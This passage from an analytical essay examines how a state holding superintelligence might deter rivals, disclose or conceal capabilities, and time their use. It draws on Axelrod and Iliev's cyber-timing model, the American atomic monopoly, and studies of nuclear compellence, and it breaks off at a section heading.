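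They also question whether the threat is believable. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the prediction behind MAIM that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the task is to find measures that stabilise the situation. This fairly answers critics who call MAIM reckless, but it doesn't show that the resulting standoff would be stable.

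Delaney, who collected the critiques and replies and added his own points, gives more specific answers. He thinks a vague red line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. He also points out that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. On the number of targets, he says a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set AI development back by years. That would solve the practical problem, but it supports RAND's point about credibility, since the attacker would have to cross the nuclear threshold.

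He also puts numbers on the argument. He gives about 70 percent to the claim that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does expect this, he gives 60 percent to China launching attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives 60 percent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Together:

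0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

He thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that threats or attacks of this kind will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. That figure is the product of one analyst's estimates for each step, and it is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate gives 39 percent, and subtracting ten gives 15 percent. Even if every step is more likely than not, the whole sequence can still be something that probably won't happen.

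Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and held up in others, where discoveries must be tested and factories built. In that case, no single moment would justify a preventive attack. But gradual progress would also weaken the leader's threat, because the leader would never hold an absolute advantage over its rivals. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and consider the application and spread of AI as important as the best models, which is close to the case for continuous use. He admits that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a government that expected a sudden leap might still attack.

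Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing, and hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. The remaining threat would be to retaliate after an attack, as under MAD. MAIM needs data centres that rivals can destroy, while Mazarr wants to make them as hard to destroy as possible, so a government could not fully pursue both plans.

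### The disclosure problem

The leader's warning depends on rivals knowing what the leader can do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), compares this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life after an American nuclear attack, but has not yet told anyone. Unlike a new tank, what Green and Long call a "clandestine capability" may stop working once the enemy learns about it. Their example is a reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If the North Koreans understood which weaknesses the effort relied on, they could repair them.

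If the owner of such a capability keeps it secret, nobody fears it. If the owner announces it without proof, the adversary will probably suspect a trick. Demonstrating the capability risks losing it. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret, for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of its tracking ability.

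Early in the nuclear arms race, Brodie proposed in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* that a government should almost never demonstrate a weapon that an enemy can quickly counter, however effective it is. Atomic bombs and long-range rockets suit demonstration well because they are hard to counter. He allowed two unlikely exceptions. A defender might reveal a device just before an expected attack to shake the attacker's confidence and gain a few months. An aggressor might reveal one to force a quick concession, even though the victim could see how to counter it given a little time. Either exception might apply to a cyberweapon, but each would achieve only one result, much like a single decisive act.

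Brodie also argued that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Hiroshima made the Soviet Union intensely eager to copy the bomb and ensured that an atomic attack could never wholly surprise it. After that, secrecy could do little more than slow Soviet scientists. He thought governments had room to boast about a weapon because knowing that it exists is far from knowing how to make it. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about clandestine capabilities, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) later discussed the risk that technology spreads.

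The most damaging thing a leader could reveal about its superintelligence may be that it exists. Proving this would show every rival that superintelligence is possible and worth any expense. It would also give them the clear signal for sabotage that MAIM lacks. Unless the leader could already defend itself, trying to make its threat credible might provoke the sabotage it most needs to avoid.

### When states reveal what they have

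Most earlier research held that states have few reasons to reveal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal* (*International Security*, 2020), Green and Long qualify this for long peacetime competitions, where the political gains from looking strong can build up for years. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it isn't unique, and so could be replaced if lost, or if the state doubts that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. Their main evidence is a long case study of American operations against Soviet submarines, which fits both predictions. But the case covers only one rivalry between two states, and the weapons involved took years to develop and years to counter.

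Shorter cases in their 2017 essay make the conditions clearer. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. If the sources are right, the programme was unique and easy to counter, and Washington did not hint at it. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were a powerful, slow-moving bureaucracy that would probably resist changing its procedures.

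A superintelligence could provide either kind of capability. One hidden flaw in an enemy's command network is like CANOPY WING, and its owner should say nothing about it. A system that finds new flaws every week is more like the radio intercepts, because its owner can reveal one as proof and still have others to use. The safety of such a demonstration depends largely on how fast the rival can respond. An army that takes years to replace its software would remain exposed, but a rival with nearly as good an AI might find and repair the remaining flaws within days. A demonstration is therefore safest when the leader is far ahead, which is also when its rivals have the most reason to be afraid.

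Deception can partly solve this problem. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its case studies of deliberate disclosure, and an essay in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of both as a success in the competition with Moscow. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, similarly advises states to show what they can do and hide the technical details. A state with a superintelligent AI might send a rival government a copy of the rival's own secret plans without explaining how it obtained them. But the rival would at least know which network to search, a kind of clue that Soviet engineers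 didn't get from stealth.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the capability's owner. Holmes points out that a weapon nobody practises with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to take their effects on trust. One participant called these effects "magic pixie dust". If only a dozen officials knew about a superintelligent capability, planners might never include it in the plans it was meant to support.

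Keeping the capability secret until a crisis and then revealing it probably wouldn't help much either. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1989) concluded that the benefits of doing this would seldom, if ever, outweigh the drawbacks. The specialists who understand the revelation rank far below the leaders who decide on war, and those leaders may not learn how important it is. The leaders usually have political reasons for the confrontation, which a new weapon doesn't remove. Even if they back down, the rivalry continues and they will work on a countermeasure.

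### Could a vague belief be enough?

Perhaps the holder could avoid disclosing the capability if rivals suspected that it had one. Delaney's example of the Russian jet doesn't settle this, because Russia knows that NATO has missiles and is unsure only about when NATO would shoot. Here the rival would be unsure whether the capability exists.

Lewis mainly argues that hidden strength doesn't deter and may make an adversary overconfident. But in a footnote he allows that a very cautious enemy who respects American technology might find unknown capabilities frightening. He suggests that a state could encourage this fear by surprising its enemy with a few real revelations in peacetime. Enemy planners may then worry about what else they have missed, and leaders may come to distrust their staff's estimates. The state would have to do this sparingly, since an adversary that sees a pattern will dismiss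 the revelations as scheming.

Beliefs about a rival's capability can also be wrong. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies, in which Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull. If observers can misjudge ships in plain view, they can certainly misjudge an AI system they have never seen.

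A simple calculation shows when a suspicion might be enough. Let b be the probability, in the rival's mind, that the capability exists. If it exists, the rival expects the holder to use it with probability d if the rival defies the threat, and with probability c even if it complies. Being attacked would cost the rival L, and defiance would gain it G. Complying is better than defying if

b × (d − c) × L > G.

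The rival could also sabotage the holder's project. If sabotage works and costs S overall, complying is better than sabotage only if

b × c × L < S.

The table uses the invented values L = 100, G = 10, S = 15 and d = 80 percent. It shows how strongly the rival must believe in the capability before it complies, and at what point it would rather attack.

| Chance of attack despite compliance (c) | Belief needed to prevent defiance | Belief above which the rival prefers sabotage |
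|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | none |
| 10% | 14% | none |
| 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 30% |

If the rival trusts the holder to leave it alone when it complies, believing there is a one-in-eight chance that the capability is real is enough to deter it, and proof would do no harm. If there is a 30 percent chance of attack despite compliance, leaving the rival unsure works better than proof, because a rival that is more than half convinced will turn to sabotage. At 50 percent, no level of belief makes it comply. Better defences, which would raise S, or a believable promise of restraint, which would lower c, would widen the range of beliefs at which the rival complies.

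The calculation assumes that the rival knows what compliance means. It does if the threat enforces a simple prohibition, such as not invading a neighbour. But a government that only suspects the holder of having some powerful AI may become more cautious without knowing which of its own laboratories it would have to close to be safe. The holder would have to make a specific demand, and the rival would then ask for evidence of the capability. Scholars still dispute how often such demands have succeeded even when backed by nuclear weapons, whose existence nobody doubted.

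A state without the capability could spread the same rumours. If several governments hinted at secret superintelligences, rivals would have reason to discount every hint, including a true one. The state that had the capability could then distinguish itself only by showing what it could do.

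## A model of when to use a capability that use may destroy

The owner of a secret way into a rival's computers risks losing it by using it, but also by waiting, because the rival may find and fix the flaw anyway. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a formula for deciding when to act. They had in mind tools such as zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that defenders don't yet know about, but nothing in the formula is specific to computers.

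### Surprise as something to spend

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had worked on the general problem 35 years earlier, in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). It considers double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether today's event is important enough to justify that risk. One of the paper's notes discusses Anthony Cave Brown's claim that Britain deliberately left Coventry exposed to a German air raid to protect Ultra, its source of decoded German messages. The historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this claim.

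Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die game in which a player can stop at any roll but pays to keep playing, so waiting for a better roll helps only up to a point. Accepting the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better earns $8.25, the highest possible average, while holding out for a six loses $3.

He also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. A government that has watched a rival through many minor disputes has seen only the capabilities the rival was willing to risk in them. If a state used superintelligence only for routine espionage, other states could not conclude that it had no more harmful capability in reserve.

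### How the formula works

In each period, say a year, the owner learns how much is at stake and decides whether to use the capability. The owner knows how likely different stakes are in future years, but not when the stakes will be high. Axelrod and Iliev describe the capability with two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner doesn't use it now. A discount factor, w, makes later gains count for less, so at w = 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.

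The owner chooses a threshold, T, and acts whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they do so in a given period, and G the average stakes when they do. The value of the capability is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first part covers periods in which the owner acts. It collects G and keeps a capability worth V with probability S. The second part covers periods in which it waits, collects nothing, and keeps the capability with probability P. Solving for V gives

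V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)].

The owner calculates V for each possible threshold and picks the one that gives the highest V. As a shortcut, it should act whenever the stakes exceed w(P − S)V. This is the value it expects to lose by acting now rather than waiting, because acting lowers its chance of having the capability next year from P to S.

Stealth (S) and persistence (P) both make a capability more valuable, but persistence favors waiting for higher stakes, while stealth favors using the capability at lower stakes. In the paper's tables, the roll of a die sets the stakes and w is 0.9. When S is half of P, raising P from 0.1 to 1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 4. When P stays at 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and nearly triples the capability's value.

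### One die, three policies

The contrast is clearer with more extreme values of S and P. The table shows the capability's value under each policy, using the same die and w.

| Act on a roll of | S = 0, P = 1 | S = 0, P = 0.2 | S = P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 4.00 | 1.18 | 6.90 |
| 5 or more | **4.58** | 2.08 | 12.64 |
| 4 or more | 4.55 | 2.75 | 17.24 |
| 3 or more | 4.29 | 3.19 | 20.69 |
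| 2 or more | 3.92 | 3.44 | 22.99 |
| anything | 3.50 | **3.50** | **24.14** |

A capability that works only once but would last indefinitely if unused is worth saving for a roll of 5 or 6. If it works only once and has a 20 percent chance of lasting another year unused, the owner should use it immediately, even on a roll of 1. If using it doesn't make it less likely to last, the owner should use it every year, for a total worth about five times as much as the best single attack.

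Both columns with S = 0 describe a single decisive act, differing only in its timing. The last column describes continuous use. No column describes a held threat, because in this model an unused capability frightens nobody and its owner gains nothing by waiting.

### Adding the value of a threat

A held threat needs one more term, which Axelrod and Iliev don't include. The following extension is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that the owner reveals the capability and gains h in every period in which it holds it without using it, because rivals behave more cautiously. The formula becomes

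V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)(h + wPV).

Revealing it also has a price. Rivals start looking for the flaw, which was the problem that Green and Long found with clandestine capabilities. Suppose this cuts P from 1 to 0.7 for the capability that works only once. If the owner still attacks on a 5 or 6, the capability is worth

V = (1.83 + 0.67h) / 0.58.

Secrecy was worth 4.58, so openness is better only if h exceeds about 1.24. No other threshold makes openness better at a lower h. The threat would have to yield more each year than a fifth of what an average attack would.

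With h a little above 1.24, the owner should still attack on a 5 or 6 rather than only threaten. Above about 1.75 it should attack only on a 6, and above about 2.22 it should never attack. That last range is the only one where the capability is worth most when nobody uses it, as people say of nuclear weapons.

The figure of 1.24 depends heavily on how much disclosure helps the defender. If P fell only to 0.9, an h of about 0.41 would be enough, while a fall to 0.5 would require about 2.06. If disclosure did not reduce P at all, as was nearly the case with atomic bombs, any gain from the threat would make openness better. The figure would also drop to about 0.62 if the owner received h in the year of the attack as well.

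### Stuxnet and the other cases

Axelrod and Iliev compare their model with four episodes. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected the controls of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. The worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, hid the change from the control panel, and erased itself afterwards. It went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay to Iran's programme at about six months.

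The worm relied on four zero-day exploits, and Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low, since fixing any one of the flaws might have stopped it. Its stealth was comparatively good. The stakes were high for the United States and Israel because delaying Iran's nuclear program was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than after. In the model, these conditions favor using the weapon as soon as possible, and Axelrod and Iliev think this is what happened.

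The inference about persistence is weaker than it looks. They also report that over three years researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox. At that rate, there is more than a 90 percent chance that nobody would rediscover any of four such flaws within a year. The flaws Stuxnet exploited may have been easier to find, or Iran may have been about to change its equipment, but they measured neither possibility.

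Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations. Aramco noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such low stealth should have favoured waiting, so the paper attributes the timing to the stakes. It argues that Iran, soon after the world learned of Stuxnet, wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. Mistakes in the code suggest the attackers were in a hurry.

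Chinese military espionage is the closest of the four to continuous use. Victims often discovered it, but many failed to patch even known flaws, so the same methods kept working. This makes "stealth" a slightly misleading name for surviving use, because a capability can survive even after it is discovered if the defender is slow enough.

In the remaining case, Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China then stopped exporting rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars. It controlled 97 percent of world exports of these materials. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China could have kept its hold on the market for years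 if it had not used it, and that it should have saved it for something more important than the captain's release.

They also wrote that China could no longer coerce others in the same way. That judgement now looks wrong, since China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. In the model, a capability either survives or is lost for good, even if the defenders lose interest or find that alternatives cost too much.

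The four cases show that the model's terms fit real decisions, but they are a weak test of the model. The paper judges each episode's stealth, persistence and stakes in hindsight, and with three quantities to adjust, it is easy to make most decisions look reasonable. The paper acknowledges that estimating these quantities for a particular target remains an open problem.

### Use it or lose it

If persistence falls, owners should become less choosy. The table shows by how much for a capability that works only once, again with die stakes and w = 0.9.

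| Persistence (P) | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | act on 5 or more | 4.58 |
| 0.9 | act on 4 or more | 4.20 |
| 0.7 | act on 3 or more | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | act on 2 or more | 3.60 |
| 0.2 | act on anything | 3.50 |

The value falls by less than a quarter from top to bottom, but the owner goes from waiting for a major crisis to attacking in a quiet year.

Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for zero-day exploits to lead owners to use them sooner. As more people searched for flaws, someone else would be more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the intended target, which would lower the exploit's persistence and price.

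AI has since made the search much faster. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported totals stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500, and Anthropic reports thousands for its later model Mythos. An article in The Cipher Brief predicts that such systems will expose flaws that governments have kept for years, and that every serious intelligence service will rush to replace them. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for its own operations.

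The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asks whether owners will now rush to use their 0-days. Its author, who claims no substantial background in cybersecurity, also gives reasons they might not. AI may not find the same kinds of flaw that governments prize most. The best occasions to use a 0-day may be so much more valuable than ordinary ones that waiting is still better. And owners who expect to have powerful AI tools soon may not mind losing their old stock, so they would be less anxious to use it in time.

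The model supports the argument about valuable occasions. Axelrod and Iliev note that in international affairs the biggest events matter far more than typical ones, so they use a die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. With this die and a persistence of 0.5, the owner of a single-use capability should wait for a payoff of 8 or more, whereas with an ordinary die the owner should act on a 2 or more.

An owner that can probably replace a used capability cares less about losing its old stock, as the post suggests, but it also has less reason to save it. Suppose the owner of the capability that works once and never spoils finds an equally good one after each use, in time for the next period, with probability r. In the formula, r takes the place of S. If r is 0.5, the owner should act on a 4 or more, and the capability is worth 7.69. If r is 0.9, it should act on a 2 or more, and the value rises to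 about 19. A superintelligence that could nearly always find another flaw would therefore be worth using almost continuously, even if every flaw worked only once.

Figures for 2026 don't yet show a rush. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to TechRadar's summary of the report, *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), the number of flaws found each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. But the number of zero-days that attackers exploited rose only from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Most of the growth in exploitation involved flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI makes it easy to work out an attack from a published patch. The count excludes undetected attacks,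 so a government quietly using up its best exploits would not appear in it.

Defenders also differ in how quickly they respond. Che reports in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that one week after a serious flaw in the programming language PHP was disclosed, the United States had repaired over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4 percent. An attacker facing the slower country could expect the same tool to survive more uses.

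### Retaliation, rivals and acts that end the game

The model has only one decision-maker, and the target repairs flaws with some probability but never retaliates. Axelrod and Iliev say that the owner should subtract political and other losses from its expected gain. In the die game, if retaliation subtracted 4 from the gain of every attack, the owner of a capability with S = P = 0.95 should attack only on a 5 or 6, and the capability's value would fall from about 24 to 3.4. Much continuous use of AI would avoid this loss, because running factories and planning supplies gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Such use may even improve the system, making S higher than P, in which case the owner has no reason to wait.

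The rival may also have a capability and be deciding when to use it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analysed how each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack. In the model's terms, a state that expects to be hit first assigns its own capability a lower persistence and becomes readier to use it. Its rival sees this and does the same. Axelrod and Iliev treat persistence as a fixed property of the capability and its target, and leave the contest between two owners to future research.

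The model's most important omission for superintelligence is a decisive act, which is supposed to settle the stakes in all later years. The model assumes that those stakes don't depend on what the owner does now. Suppose that a decisive act would bring a prize K whenever it came. Acting now yields K, and waiting a year yields at most wPK, which is less. The owner should therefore act at once, even if the capability would never spoil.

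That changes if success is uncertain and the odds are improving. With w = 0.9 and P = 1, an owner with an 80 percent chance of success should wait a year if it expects the chance to rise above about 89 percent. Retaliation makes the requirement much stricter. If a failed attack would lose the owner ten times what a successful one would gain, the owner needs a better than 10 in 11 chance of success for attacking to be better than doing nothing.

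## What the American atomic monopoly and nuclear threats achieved

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one of its own. This is the closest case of one state alone holding a decisive capability and having to choose how to use it. The United States used two bombs against Japan, kept the rest in reserve, and let its monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union.

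### Two bombs and a surrender

American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Between the two attacks, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan and invaded Manchuria, which Japan occupied. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his position, and he announced the surrender on 15 August.

Because these shocks came within three days, historians can't easily separate their effects. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack mattered more, since Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Sadao Asada gives more weight to the bombs, which he thinks strengthened the leaders who wanted peace and gave the army an excuse for defeat. In either case, Japan was already under blockade, had lost most of its navy and dozens of its cities, and could not retaliate. The bombs helped end a war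 the United States was winning, which is a much smaller achievement than disarming a rival at full strength.

The bombs were also part of a threat. After Hiroshima, Truman warned Japan that more attacks would follow if it didn't surrender. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count this as a successful nuclear threat, though they don't claim it was the only reason Japan surrendered. On 10 August the next bomb was about a week from being ready, but Japan's leaders had no way to know that.

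### A small stockpile

The historian David Rosenberg reports in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the United States had two atomic weapons at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. None of these weapons was assembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. By June 1950 there were nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, but the monopoly had ended ten months earlier.

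American war plans relied on bombing Soviet cities, a strategy that *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) calls the "atomic blitz". In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee how well the strategy would work. The committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet troops might meanwhile have occupied much of western Europe. The monopoly therefore probably never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

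### What the Soviet Union conceded

The Soviet Union made few concessions that anyone can trace to the bomb. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. He came home without an agreement. In February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support.

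The United States also tried to trade the monopoly away. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the proposed inspections. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima and preferred to continue it. He had little reason to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain, and he could expect to have his own bomb within years. Aschenbrenner's deal for superintelligence would similarly offer shared benefits in return for limits.

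The most serious test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to Berlin's western sectors. The United States and Britain began to supply the sectors by air. In July Washington sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but none of them had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

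American officials concluded that this mixture of restraint and resolve had worked and might work again. But the monopoly had not stopped the Soviet Union from starting the blockade, and the airlift's success gave Moscow a good reason to end it. Downes and Glaser classify the American signal as deterrence because it was meant to keep the crisis from getting worse. Their list of nuclear threats meant to compel a change includes none against the Soviet Union during the monopoly. Truman's supposed ultimatum over Iran would qualify, but no one has shown that he delivered it. We therefore can't tell from the monopoly years whether such threats against Moscow would have worked.

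In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years earlier. A government that wants to wait until its odds improve has to know how long its lead will last.

### Preventive war, 1945 to 1954

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a large arsenal. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs approved a report on what the bomb meant for strategy, and the idea of preventive war influenced their planning. The historian Gentile notes that leaders often advocated it cryptically, because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

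Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) describes how widespread the idea was, from 1945 to late 1954, that the United States should use its atomic lead before losing it. Supporters saw the lead as a "wasting asset" because it would lose value while the United States waited. They included Air Force officers and civilians such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Winston Churchill argued during the monopoly for a showdown with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

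The Soviet test made the question more urgent. From February to April 1950, Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret strategy paper for Truman. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior* reports that Nitze thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team nevertheless rejected preventive war. They thought an atomic attack would do great damage but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could then overrun much of Europe and Asia. They also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and doubted that victory would settle the ideological conflict.

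Truman's government enforced this position in public. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech calling for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the commander of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, reconsidered preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, duty to future generations might require the United States to start the war at the best moment. But in 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Late that year his administration's security policy ruled out preventive war. Eisenhower's question is a practical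 objection to a single decisive act, since even complete success would have left the winner with decades of work.

Trachtenberg argues that the changing military balance still affected policy. In 1950 and 1951, American leaders thought they were badly prepared for a general war and tried not to widen the Korean War. By 1953, after a large military build-up, they were more willing to risk widening it. A state can thus gain from military superiority without attacking or openly threatening anyone, though the gain is hard to measure.

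Only some of the reasons for rejecting preventive war apply to superintelligence. If American leaders could have disarmed the Soviet Union overnight, they would not have had to fear for western Europe or doubt that bombing would work, but they would still have faced the moral objection and the problem of governing the defeated country. It is hard to say how much the moral objection restrained them, because the attack also looked unlikely to succeed.

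### Do nuclear-armed states get their way more often?

One case can't show how well nuclear threats usually work, so political scientists have compared many cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book, presents their evidence at length. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use force if it didn't get it. Some demands came from several states together, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

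In this study, a threat counts as successful only if the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their target had none succeeded only 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rest. Adjusted for the stakes, conventional strength and other differences, the estimated chance of success is 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without them. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, so nuclear weapons don't seem to help threats succeed, but the result doesn't show that they hurt. Looser definitions of success gave the same result, as did leaving out the years before 1945.

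Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by the kind of damage nuclear weapons do. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact, free hostages or rescue civilians. Using one to enforce a demand would bring such severe international backlash that the target may not believe the threat. The country making the threat also rarely has enough at stake to accept that backlash, since its survival is seldom in danger.

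Kroenig (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same issue of *International Organization*. He studied 52 pairs of opposing states from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. States with the larger arsenal achieved their goals a little over half the time, and those with the smaller arsenal roughly one time in six. He argues that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one and hold out longer, even if both sides could retaliate.

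Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed challengers backed their demands with shows of force 78 percent of the time and other challengers 74 percent, a difference too small to mean much. If superiority worked in the way just described, nuclear-armed states might be expected to push harder in crises than others.

Kroenig's main comparison also provides little evidence about monopolies, because both sides had nuclear weapons. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied 36 crises in which at least one state had nuclear weapons. According to Downes and Glaser, Beardsley and Asal found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, and that this advantage shrank or disappeared when its opponent was also nuclear-armed. This contradicts Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding on monopolies.

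### Why the studies disagree

Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal all used the International Crisis Behavior database, but according to *Standoffs*, about 85 percent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other.

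The studies also define success differently. In 1991, the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait after it rejected an American ultimatum to leave. Studies of who achieved their goals in the crisis often count this as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because the United States had to fight. Their definition is more useful for judging what a held threat can achieve, while the other is better for judging overall power, including the ability to win by force.

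Some crises are hard to classify under any rule. Reviewing Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley uses the Cuban missile crisis to question how they decide which state is the challenger. The Soviet Union started that crisis by putting missiles in Cuba, but the United States demanded their removal. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) conclude from the same crisis that seeking nuclear superiority is a "fool's gambit".

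Kroenig objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were new and gave implausible results. In some of their models, threats succeeded more often when the state making them had a weaker army or no nuclear weapons. A reader answered that the conventional balance was statistically significant in only one of 69 models. Kroenig replied that the challenger's own nuclear weapons had a significant negative effect in 10 of 29. Another reader suggested that weak states might pick only fights they could win, which would raise their success rate without giving them more power. Kroenig rejected this, but it is a plausible reason to distrust raw success rates in either dataset.

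Kroenig's results also have problems. When Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority*, an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter most. They warned against drawing any strong conclusions, because the sample is small and the results depend on the choice of statistical model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that results also conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so a study's answer depends on which crises it includes.

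### Ten real nuclear threats

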